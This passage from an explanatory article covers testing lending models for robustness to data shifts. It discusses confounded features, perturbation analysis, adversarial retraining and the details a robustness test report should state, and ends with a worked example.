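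There is a good case for keeping a fragile feature that predicts well. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study by Nastl and Hardt of 16 real tabular datasets. Models that used every available feature did better than models restricted to likely causes of the outcome, both on data like their training data and under real shifts in the data.

Reddy and colleagues attribute this to hidden confounders, unrecorded factors that influence both the features and the outcome. Suppose people who lose their jobs make fewer calls and default more often, but the lender has no record of job losses. Making fewer calls doesn't cause default, but if a factory closes, phone use may be the only sign of the job losses in the lender's data, and a lender that drops phone use from its model loses that information.

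*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) argues that choosing features by their causal role may not produce the lowest error on familiar data, but can help when the correlations between features change. Good results on public datasets also don't show how well a feature would predict once borrowers learn that the lender rewards it and try to manipulate it. The case for keeping a feature is therefore strongest when its values contain errors but are hard to fake. If people can change it easily, the lender should at least reduce its weight.

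Retraining works best when developers know which change the model should resist. *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) calculates the smallest disturbance to a dataset that would raise a model's error to a chosen level. Allowing only one feature's values to change shows how sensitive the model is to that feature.

They applied this to a neural network that predicted incomes from US survey data. It was most sensitive to the feature that recorded whether someone was American Indian. The network was 82 per cent accurate overall but only about 72 per cent accurate for the racial group on which it performed worst. Adversarial training that perturbed only the American Indian feature improved the worst group's accuracy more than training that perturbed all the racial features. To predict deaths from COVID-19, they trained separate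 models for different age groups. This improved the F1 score for the youngest and oldest patients, though each model had fewer cases to learn from.

Training a model to withstand one kind of change may not protect it against another. In the income task, adversarial training made the network more stable when values changed, while a method that gives more weight to badly predicted cases worked better when the mix of people changed. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that its robust model had a better AUC and more accurate probabilities than a standard one, averaged over 5,000 perturbed test sets for each problem, but the researchers generated those test sets themselves. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* cites evidence that related methods were ineffective against real shifts in tabular data. A lender should therefore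 test a retrained model on later loans before concluding that it is more robust.

### What a test report must state

Nobody can check a claim that a model "withstood 5 per cent noise". Another tester would need the following information to repeat the test and judge the result:

- The version of the model, the period its training data cover and the cases used in the test.
- The features that the tester changed, how the tester chose them and which ones the test left out.
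- The method and random seed, the budget in the original units and the share of values that actually changed.
- The reason to expect the correct answer to stay the same or, in a paired test, the expected direction and size of the change.
- The results before and after the perturbation, the decision cut-off, the number of copies and the margin of error.
- The results for planted shortcuts, including those that the test missed.
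- The pass mark and the date on which the lender set it.
- Every failure, the remedy and the result of a repeat test on the changed model.

Taori and colleagues recommend allowing for ordinary accuracy and adding tests on natural shifts, so a report should also include results on later loans when that data is available. If the tester tried several budgets or methods, the report has to give all the results, because it is easy to find a test that the model passes.

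The margin of error should reflect the number of applicants, not the number of copies made of each one. If no decisions flip in a random sample of 300 applicants, the true share of applicants whose decisions would flip could still be about 1 per cent. Making 50 copies of each applicant gives 15,000 predictions but still covers only 300 people.

A lender could report, for example, that it drew income errors from 200 audited files and applied them to 3,000 applications from March 2026. The errors changed 15 per cent of the incomes, by a median of $4,000. The AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.77, and 2.1 per cent of decisions (plus or minus about half a percentage point) flipped at a cut-off of 10 per cent. The lender had set a limit of 3 per cent on flipped decisions before the test.
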